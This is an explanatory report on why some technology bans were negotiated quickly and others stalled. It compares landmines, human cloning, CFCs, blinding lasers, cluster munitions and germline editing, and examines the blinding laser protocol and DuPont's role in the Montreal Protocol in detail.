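# Why some technology bans arrive quickly while others stall for decades

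## What counts as a ban, and how long six of them took

Governments have banned some technologies within months of opening talks, and have discussed others for years without agreeing on a binding rule. The ban on anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, was quick. In October 1996, at the close of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister called on other governments to return in December 1997 and sign a total ban. *Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 1997* (1997), a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists the steps in between: an Austrian draft, meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and a conference of less than three weeks in Oslo, where eighty-nine states adopted the text. The treaty opened for signature on 3 December 1997, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. Diplomats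 call these fourteen months the Ottawa Process.

United Nations talks on human cloning started from wider agreement but ended without a treaty. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2017) recounts that France and Germany proposed a convention in 2001 against reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. All 191 member states accepted that aim, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban*, but they split over whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, and in March 2005 it adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The official record of these votes is the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International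 Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*.

The comparison includes four more cases. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere and were once common in sprays, refrigerators and foams. Blinding lasers are weapons designed to destroy eyesight. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller ones over a wide area. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and is called heritable when a child is meant to be born with the change.

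### Treaty terms

In this comparison, a ban is a binding national or international rule that forbids making, using or transferring a technology, or phases it out by fixed dates. Bans differ in breadth. The landmine treaty forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined ground. *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995* (lagen.nu, 1995) forbids only use and transfer, so a state can make and stockpile these lasers without breaking it.

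CFCs are a borderline case because the treaty restricting them did not at first require a full phase-out. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required each party to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries had special terms. This report counts the protocol as a ban because its preamble named elimination as the ultimate objective and the parties agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990. A stricter reading would date the ban to 1990 and add almost three years to the CFC figures below.

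A moratorium is an agreed or declared pause, often voluntary and usually open to review. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients to the sea so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. In 2008 the parties to the treaties on dumping at sea prohibited it in a non-binding resolution that exempted legitimate scientific research.

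Treaties become law in stages. Negotiators first adopt a treaty by agreeing on its text. States then sign it to signal their intent. Next they ratify it, formally consenting to be bound, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states. The laser protocol needed twenty ratifications. Hungary supplied the twentieth on 30 January 1998, according to a Red Cross press release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998), and the protocol took effect six months later. The UN, which keeps the treaty's official register as its depositary, lists 111 parties in *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. China joined in November 1998, but the United States did not join until January 2009.

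Some treaties consist of a framework treaty, which contains general provisions, and attached protocols, which contain the actual prohibitions. States can then add a rule without reopening the rest. The ozone agreements follow this pattern, with the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. For weapons, the framework is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in October 1980 and in force since 1983. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists its five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another. Membership varies by protocol. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, the laser protocol 109, and the protocol on explosive remnants 97.

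New CCW protocols pass under the consensus rule, which lets any one state block a decision. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that in January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose having a laser protocol at all, which was enough to block one. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the laser ban. Majority voting removes the veto but doesn't guarantee a result. The General Assembly could decide on cloning by majority vote, and it shelved the talks by a margin of one.

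### Three clocks

How long a ban took depends on where the count starts and stops. The *warning clock* runs from the first credible warning about a technology to the day a rule enters into force, when it first binds anyone. The *negotiation clock* runs from the start of formal negotiation on that rule to its adoption. The *ratification clock* runs from adoption to entry into force.

Nearly all the dates in the last two timelines come from official pages. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records when the CFC rules took effect. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History* gives the dates of that treaty's adoption and entry into force, and The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* reprints the February 2007 declaration that opened the Oslo Process, the negotiation that led to the treaty.

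The starting dates on the warning clock are judgements, because nobody keeps a register of first warnings. The clock for CFCs starts in 1973, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the threat to the ozone layer. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers that same year, and in 1974 seven states proposed one on fragmentation weapons meant for use against people, which include many cluster munitions. The table uses 1980 for landmines, when the CCW's original protocol on mines showed that governments already saw a problem, but the first warnings were certainly older. The clocks for cloning and germline editing both start in 1997, cloning with the news of Dolly the sheep and germline editing with the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, although concern about germline editing was also older.

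| Technology | Warning clock | Negotiation clock | Ratification clock | Binding global rule | Source of treaty dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1973 to 1 January 1989: about 16 years | 23 May 1985 to 16 September 1987: 28 months | 16 months | Yes | UNEP; UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office |
| Blinding lasers | 1973 to 30 July 1998: about 25 years | January 1995 to 13 October 1995: 9 months | 34 months | Yes | Doswald-Beck; United Nations |
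| Landmines | 1980 to 1 March 1999: about 18 years | 5 October 1996 to 18 September 1997: 11 months | 17 months | Yes | lagen.nu; UNODA |
| Cluster munitions | 1974 to 1 August 2010: about 36 years | 23 February 2007 to 30 May 2008: 15 months | 26 months | Yes | The Monitor; Convention on Cluster Munitions |
| Human cloning | 1997, still running | 12 December 2001 to 8 March 2005: 39 months, ending in a non-binding declaration | Not started | **None** (European protocol only) | United Nations |
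| Germline editing | 1997, still running | No global treaty negotiation | Not started | **None** (European convention only) | No global treaty |

"Global" in the table means open to all states, since no treaty binds a state that stays out. The two technologies with empty rows are under binding rules in part of Europe. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*, allows interventions on the genome only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The convention took effect in December 1999, and a separate protocol against cloning human beings took effect in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2021) lists 29 states that had ratified the convention and 24 that had ratified the protocol. Germany and the United Kingdom had signed neither.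 The European cloning ban was in force about four years after the news of Dolly, a shorter wait than for any of the four global bans.

### One ban on all three clocks

How long it took to ban blinding lasers depends heavily on the starting date. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973. Counted from then, adoption took 22 years and a binding rule took 25. Few governments were interested for much of that time. According to Doswald-Beck, when Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most states didn't know such weapons were being developed and thought they were science fiction.

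The ICRC convened its first expert meeting on laser weapons in 1989, six years before the ban was adopted. Governments negotiated for only the last nine months of that period, starting with a preparatory meeting in January 1995 that gave lasers two working sessions. The main conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Its main business was landmines, and the chairman of the committee on lasers set aside four half-days for lasers. The conference adopted the ban eighteen days after it opened.

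The protocol then took 34 months to enter into force, longer than any of the other three global bans, although it needed only 20 ratifications and the cluster munitions treaty needed 30. The delay may have had little to do with lasers, because Doswald-Beck expected most governments to send the protocol to their parliaments together with the revised CCW protocol on landmines, which negotiators did not finish until May 1996. Sweden, after two decades of advocacy, did not consent to be bound until January 1997.

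### Which clock to use

The ranking of the four global bans by speed depends on which clock is used. The CFC ban was the fastest on the warning and ratification clocks but the slowest on the negotiation clock. The ban on blinding lasers was third on the warning clock, fastest on the negotiation clock and slowest on the ratification clock. Only the landmine ban had the same rank on all three clocks, coming second each time.

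Some of this reshuffling comes from the choice of starting dates. The CFC count starts in May 1985, when UNEP's governing council adopted the decision under which its executive director later convened the Montreal conference. Counting from December 1986, when the working group that drafted the protocol first met, gives nine months, the same as for lasers. The laser negotiation would lengthen to 22 months if the count began in December 1993, because Sweden had already secured room for a new protocol in that month's documents requesting the Vienna conference. Counting only the final conference would not solve the problem, since the Montreal conference lasted three days and delegates started with a seventh revised draft.

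Differences of a few months between the completed bans therefore mean little, but two larger contrasts hold under any reasonable choice of dates. Governments negotiated each of the four global bans in under two and a half years, whereas the cloning talks ran for more than three and produced no treaty. In the cases that look slow, most of the delay came before negotiation began, including about 33 of the 36 years for cluster munitions. Gupta and colleagues write that prohibitory regimes generally evolve over lengthy periods, and they cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a small coalition of states set in motion in 1998 and which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. Their generalisation also fits these cases when measured from the first initiative, but it does not fit the time spent negotiating.

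From here on, "quick" and "slow" refer to the negotiation clock unless the text names another. Its dates are easier to document than those of first warnings, and it covers the period when governments were bargaining over a rule. But it leaves out the years when opposition or indifference kept a subject off the agenda, and those years made up most of the delay for lasers and cluster munitions.

### Five explanations and a condition

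There are five main explanations of why some bans come quickly and others stall, and each has a case that it fits best. The simplest is that states readily give up what they hardly need. Arkin reports that a senior Pentagon official said in 1995 that blinding lasers met no ascertainable military requirement. The second is that a ban moves when the companies making the product can profit from the ban or at least tolerate it, as the makers of CFCs eventually could. The third, which best fits landmines, is that public campaigns decide the matter by making a weapon so shameful that governments want to be seen giving it up. The fourth is the choice of forum. Talks on cluster munitions within the CCW were failing by 2006, and a group of willing states then finished a treaty outside it in little more than a year. The fifth, which best fits cloning and germline editing, is that a ban stalls when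 states agree on the core of a prohibition but not on where it should end.

Verification, a way to check whether others are following a rule, is the condition governments most often demand before accepting one. In Vienna in 1995, ten states wanted the laser protocol to ban production as well as use and transfer. Four states objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The conference left production out and adopted the ban on use and transfer without any verification.

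## The view that states quickly ban what costs them little: blinding lasers

The simplest explanation of a quick ban is that it took away little that governments wanted. Armies keep the weapons that win battles, however cruel, but can do without many others. When a weapon adds little, no army has to re-equip and no government needs concessions before it signs, so talks can be short. Even a useful weapon can fit this explanation if a state would lose little by giving it up, given its other means to the same end and everything the treaty still permits.

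Three studies of past weapons bans support this argument, and blinding lasers seem to fit it well. The timing is a difficulty, though, because the United States opposed any ban on these lasers until six weeks before negotiators adopted one.

### What makes a weapon easy to ban

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) examines why states accepted some limits on weapons and refused others, using the history of weapons law from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons. Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, traced part of the answer to six properties of the weapons: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

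Effectiveness probably matters most. It includes access, the power to reach enemies other weapons can't, and dominance, the power to decide a battle or a war. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in fortified positions, and states have agreed only to restrict their use near civilians. Nuclear weapons give dominance, and the states that own them have refused any specific ban on their use.

Deployment also works against a ban, because armies rarely give up weapons they have already fielded in large numbers, though they sometimes accept lesser limits. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the military or social order, are hard to suppress too. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, a threat to mounted nobles, without success. Weapons are easier to ban when they lack medical compatibility, meaning that ordinary field hospitals cannot treat the wounds. This helps explain the early agreement on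 fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Notoriety, or public revulsion, makes a ban more likely, whether the revulsion is instinctive or the result of a campaign. Novelty does not clearly predict whether states will accept a ban. They accepted early limits on chemical weapons but resisted them for submarines and, as Watts notes, for blinding lasers.

Crootof (2015), also a law professor, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that states will not voluntarily give up weapons that are both lawful and uniquely effective. Crootof identified eight factors behind successful bans, which Scharre and Lamberth (2022) summarise in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, how useful it has proved, and whether it does something no other weapon can. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier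 regulation, public opinion, and how many states support the ban and which ones. Crootof (2015) later merged this list with Watts's into twelve traits in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, to argue that the laser ban is a poor model for banning autonomous weapons.

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (a US think tank), and Lamberth, formerly of the center, argue that limits on a weapon are most likely to succeed when they are both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political or strategic stability. Each state also weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to stop enemies from using it. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can comply with it, whether states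 can verify that others are complying, and how many states have to agree.

All three studies give military value the most weight, though not as the only factor, and all treat a weapon with unique capabilities as the hardest to ban. Scharre and Lamberth point out that most states have renounced gas even though it is still useful, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that hamper their breathing and aim. Watts treats a weapon's disruptiveness as a sign that a ban will fail, while Scharre and Lamberth count it among the reasons states want a ban. These positions are compatible, because established powers have often asked for limits on disruptive weapons and have rarely got them.

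The scholars drew their factors from past cases and then used them to explain many of the same cases, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A weapon's value is also hard to judge after a ban, because armies that gave it up early never found out how useful it could be. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may outweigh a weapon's properties. The scholars also sought to explain whether limits succeed, which Scharre and Lamberth define as restraining what states do, and none of them measured how long the negotiations took. Using their studies to explain speed therefore goes beyond their evidence.

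### From indifference to a draft, 1986 to January 1995

Sweden had raised the issue of laser weapons in the 1970s without success. In 1986 it tried again, with Switzerland, at an international conference of governments and Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution would have declared that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck recounts that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the wording, and that there was little debate because few of the others took the threat seriously. The conference instead appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden then took its proposal to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 1986 and 1987, and met the same indifference.

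The US Army set out the legal case against a ban in September 1988, in an opinion reprinted as ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). W. Hays Parks, the Army lawyer who prepared it, argued that bullets and shell fragments also blind people and often kill them, so a laser injury was more humane. He thought a ban would also lead to contradictions, since a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind a soldier riding on the outside, but nobody could lawfully aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. He cited the failed attempts at a rule since the 1970s as evidence that states regarded the weapon as legal.

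Meanwhile the ICRC was investigating whether the threat was real. It had noticed articles on blinding weapons in military journals, and between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts. The first, in June 1989, considered whether anyone was likely to make the weapons on any scale and whether they would usually blind their targets. In mid-1990, specialists in lasers and eye injuries studied the technical and medical questions. That November, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a rule had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but most of them favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

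Governments did not act on this advice for several years. The ICRC prepared a resolution for the Red Cross conference due at the end of 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference before anyone could negotiate it. A better opportunity came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The review conference was meant to strengthen the rules on landmines, and most governments were reluctant to spend time on a weapon that nobody was using. It also seemed likely to apply the consensus rule to any new protocol.

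The ICRC therefore campaigned for a ban. In September 1994 it published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and it sent delegates to several capitals. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' organisations joined its call. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke on the subject at a preparatory meeting in August 1994 had already approved of banning the use of lasers to blind. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one.

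### The American reversal

President Clinton defended the American position in February 1995, in letters to Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, who had asked the government to support a ban. He wrote that talks on lasers risked diverting attention from landmines, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). Peters, who attended the review conference for Human Rights Watch, found this unconvincing because the three politicians were also prominent in the campaign against landmines.

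That spring Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that the two products discouraged campaigners at first but turned out to help them. Ministries that had thought such weapons were far off could now see that they were nearing sale and would spread beyond a few armies.

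In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five active and five dormant. According to Doswald-Beck, the report and the press coverage prompted a high-level study in the Department of Defense. On 31 July, 51 senators and representatives wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban. Perry found little enthusiasm among senior officers for blinding as either a useful or an appropriate method. Peters quotes an official, Jan Lodal, as saying that there was no ascertainable military requirement for the weapons and that blinding was "something that many people were uncomfortable with". Lodal therefore gave distaste as well as low military value as a reason.

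On 31 August the Army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for fifty rifle-mounted lasers and 25 low-power training units. The full programme, worth $275 million, was planned to include about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations to ban them.

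The new policy referred to "unenhanced vision", meaning eyesight without binoculars or gun sights. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) criticised this phrase because it seemed to protect the rifle laser and every other existing programme. But on 5 October, during the Vienna conference, the Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the rifle laser. By then China, which had taken no position beforehand, had told the conference it was ready to negotiate. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

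### What the protocol leaves legal

Article 1 closely follows Perry's announcement. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon that also had another use. The ICRC pressed for a clearer text, and the final version covers weapons for which blinding is the sole combat function or one of several.

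The hardest argument was about lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide other weapons to their targets. The January draft would have prohibited the use of any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Britain added that it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals.

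The compromise in Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people when they use lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use. Negotiators added a reference to lasers used against optical equipment during informal talks on the evening of 3 October, apparently to win over certain delegations. This addition is controversial because a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them and burns the user's eye without harming the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and so falls outside the exemption, while Peters considers the clause a significant loophole.

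Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale suited the blurred vision of cataract patients better than the damage lasers do to the retina, but they kept it because it was the only internationally recognised measure.

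The definition covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, so it leaves dazzlers legal. Dazzlers are designed to blind people temporarily, and American forces used them in Iraq. Scharre and Lamberth regard them as the main reason states gave up little by accepting the ban, since they let an army incapacitate an enemy temporarily with less suffering. But Doswald-Beck notes that a laser that dazzles at one distance will permanently blind at a shorter one, and some experts consulted by Human Rights Watch thought it impossible to build one that could only dazzle.

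Lasers that kill are also legal. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* discusses a $40 million laser that the US Navy had installed on a ship to burn small boats and aircraft. The protocol would not stop the Navy from using such a weapon to kill enemy sailors. Crootof calls the distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre" but thinks it explains the ban's success, because states knew exactly which capability they were giving up and kept the rest.

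The protocol required states to give up little, partly because negotiators narrowed it. They began with a rule that some armies thought would interfere with their ordinary equipment, and they cut it back until it covered a weapon that no army had fielded on any scale. This makes bans harder to predict from a weapon's properties, since much of what states give up depends on how the rule defines the weapon.

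### Membership and compliance

The protocol had 104 parties in July 2015 and only five more by July 2023. Watts found that nearly a third of the parties in 2015 had joined more than five years after the protocol took effect. Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, both Koreas and Syria were among the states still outside it then. Iran had told the Vienna conference that it considered any intentional blinding with lasers in battle illegal under the protocol.

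On 1 November 1995, less than three weeks after the protocol was adopted, Parks wrote in a preliminary analysis for the US Army that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. On this reading, the protocol banned only mass blinding. Leahy and Evans protested that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. Perry sided with them in May 1996 and confirmed that the ban protected individual soldiers. He added that the department did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use, although the protocol allowed their development.

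According to Crootof, by November 2015 no party had violated the protocol and no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth reported in 2022 that no military had fielded such weapons, which they attribute partly to the ban's narrowness. That record fits the view that states quickly ban what they can easily give up, because they have had little reason to break a rule that leaves them so many alternatives. It is weaker evidence that the protocol would restrain a state that badly wanted the weapon, especially as the protocol provides for no inspections.

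### Does low cost explain the timing?

The view that states banned blinding lasers because they would lose little can explain why the ban came in 1995 only if they had recently stood to lose more. The table applies Crootof's twelve traits to blinding lasers and compares October 1995 with 1986, when the Red Cross conference turned down the Swedish and Swiss resolution. The entries are judgements based on the history above.

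| Trait that favours a ban | Blinding lasers in October 1995 | Change since 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Disputed | Little |
| Other means achieve a similar result | Yes | Little |
| It is familiar and its effects are well understood | New weapon, but well-studied injuries | Stronger, after the expert meetings |
| Earlier rules cover it or similar weapons | Barely: a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous peacetime activities, including laser use | Slightly stronger |
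| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes | Little |
| Armies have not yet adopted it | Largely true | Weaker, as production was near |
| It causes needless injury | Disputed | Stronger, after the expert meetings |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | None |
| It is notorious | To some extent | **Much stronger** |
| States are committed to a rule | Yes | **Much stronger** |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | **Much stronger** |
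| Violations can be identified | Partly: a measurable threshold, but no inspections | Stronger |

The traits in the first two rows bear most directly on what a military would lose from a ban, and they had changed little. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapons had very limited military use. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them over two decades without fully fielding a single system. It sent two vehicle-mounted Stingray lasers to the Gulf War in 1991 but never used them. Watts likewise sees no significant advantage over other direct-fire weapons, since a laser needs a clear line of sight and reaches no target that a gun cannot. Scharre and Lamberth, however, think blinding lasers would undoubtedly have military value. Either way, that value had not suddenly collapsed in 1995, and the United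 States had opposed a ban throughout.

Defenders of the low-cost view can reasonably answer that governments act on the costs they perceive. The Pentagon may not have known how little its officers wanted the weapon until it asked them during its review in the summer of 1995. This would explain why its position changed so quickly, but not why it carried out a review at all. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report and the pressure that followed. As a lawyer for the ICRC, she had an interest in showing that campaigning worked, and so did Peters as a consultant to Human Rights Watch. The order of events supports their account, but it can't show that the Pentagon would have kept its old policy without the pressure.

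The benefits of a ban had also grown. A Pentagon spokesman said on 12 October 1995 that the United States had an opportunity to stop the proliferation of a dangerous new weapon. A Marine Corps document warned that marines who looked at the enemy through binoculars or laser range-finders risked permanent blindness. Norinco's sales leaflet made the threat harder to dismiss. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, the wish to restrain others had begun to outweigh the wish to keep the weapon. This is still an argument about gains and losses, but it depends as much on what rivals were selling as on the weapon's low value to the United States.

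The Pentagon's cancellation of the rifle laser is hard to explain solely by how little the United States had to lose. The Army had classified the laser as a weapon against optical equipment, and the protocol's final text arguably allowed such weapons. The Pentagon still cancelled it, five weeks after signing the production contract and eight days before the conference adopted the protocol.

This view explains why the negotiations were short better than it explains why they happened when they did. Once the United States stopped blocking a protocol, the remaining disputes were about wording, and a small group of states settled the hardest one in an evening. None of the governments in Vienna had to destroy a stockpile or replace a weapon its army relied on.

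## The view that producers decide the pace: CFCs

No army relied on blinding lasers, but CFCs were a product worth a billion dollars a year, and makers of refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics all depended on them. Governments still agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve their consumption of CFCs, and less than three years later they agreed to phase them out completely. One explanation is that a few chemical companies set the pace, resisting regulation while it threatened their sales and supporting it once they expected to earn more from replacements.

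Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, make this argument about DuPont, the American company that was then the world's largest CFC producer. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, extends it to the years after 1987, when companies' decisions about substitutes shaped what governments thought possible. But Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty also needed political pressure and scientific knowledge, and Falkner denies that companies controlled its later revisions.

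### A scare and a stall, 1974 to 1985

CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and eye damage.

Molina and Rowland published this theory in 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. But nobody had yet observed any damage. According to *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026), a page from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, early ground measurements showed natural variation and no clear sign of depletion.

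DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household products maker, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and federal agencies then moved against non-essential aerosol uses nationwide. By the late 1970s American manufacturers had stopped using CFC propellants.

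The aerosol ban did lasting damage to the American CFC business. It left factories with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments refused to follow the American example, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban.

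In 1980, in response to a National Academy of Sciences report that predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight the proposal. The lobby was hardly needed, because public interest had faded once sprays were free of CFCs, the Reagan administration disliked the plan, and new academy reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely loss at only 2 to 4 per cent.

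DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s. Its researchers had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

### DuPont's change of position

In the spring of 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Researchers had expected a slow thinning over many years and had not predicted a loss this fast or this large. CFC production was also growing again, because sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost American aerosol market.

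In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the evidence in light of this growth. They found that rising production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested, and concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position, then publicly supported an international limit on CFCs in September 1986.

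Maxwell and Briscoe argue that producers saw even a limit at current levels as the first step towards replacing CFCs. Manufacturers in growing markets would start looking for alternatives to a chemical whose supply might run short, and DuPont was well placed to sell those alternatives.

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But the two most common CFCs were bulk chemicals with thin margins, and large customers demanded discounts. By 1987, according to Falkner, CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

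The substitutes looked like a better business than CFCs. DuPont and its competitors expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. Each one required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only the largest companies could make them. Sales volumes would be smaller, but weaker competition would allow higher margins.

No company could create this market alone, because customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs. Government limits would remove the cheaper option. Customers could also afford the increase, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. If it made up 1 per cent of a refrigerator's price, a fivefold increase would add only 4 per cent to the total. The manufacturers worried more that a sudden change might make existing equipment useless.

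The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial. DuPont officials said they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in 1988 when the company decided to abandon CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that this testimony rules out the motive, because DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, when its officials understood the commercial consequences.

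The new business also disappointed DuPont. Many electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no similar chemical, and Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. DuPont could still have had a commercial motive, which depends on what it expected in 1986, but these setbacks are evidence that regulation was not a reliable source of profit. Falkner considers the ozone treaty a second-best outcome for producers that had fought regulation for over a decade.

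### Why rivalry mattered

The CFC industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers. A group that small can organise a quick transition, but it can also organise resistance, as these companies had done since 1974. Their small number therefore cannot by itself explain why the industry's position changed in 1986, though it helps explain why one company's decision mattered so much. Falkner writes that DuPont's announcement single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front against international limits.

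European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty in order to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted limits on global production, but only limits that allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Britain and France were the most reluctant governments in the European Community (EC). Jehn, in a 2026 blog post reviewing research on the protocol, adds Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union to the opponents. All five countries were major producers. DuPont would support the treaty only if American officials ensured that it gave European companies no competitive advantage.

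The protocol required a 50 per cent cut by mid-1998, which did not closely match any company's wishes. DuPont, the industry's most cooperative company, still maintained in public that the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. The protocol went further than DuPont had asked, but its cut was much weaker than the immediate 85 per cent cut that EPA officials had said was needed to stop chlorine from accumulating.

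Competition became more useful to regulators after the treaty was signed. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. One of its vice-presidents had argued to colleagues that unless DuPont acted quickly, other producers would announce their withdrawal first and it would lose the public credit. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out. CFCs made up only 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and it was moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones.

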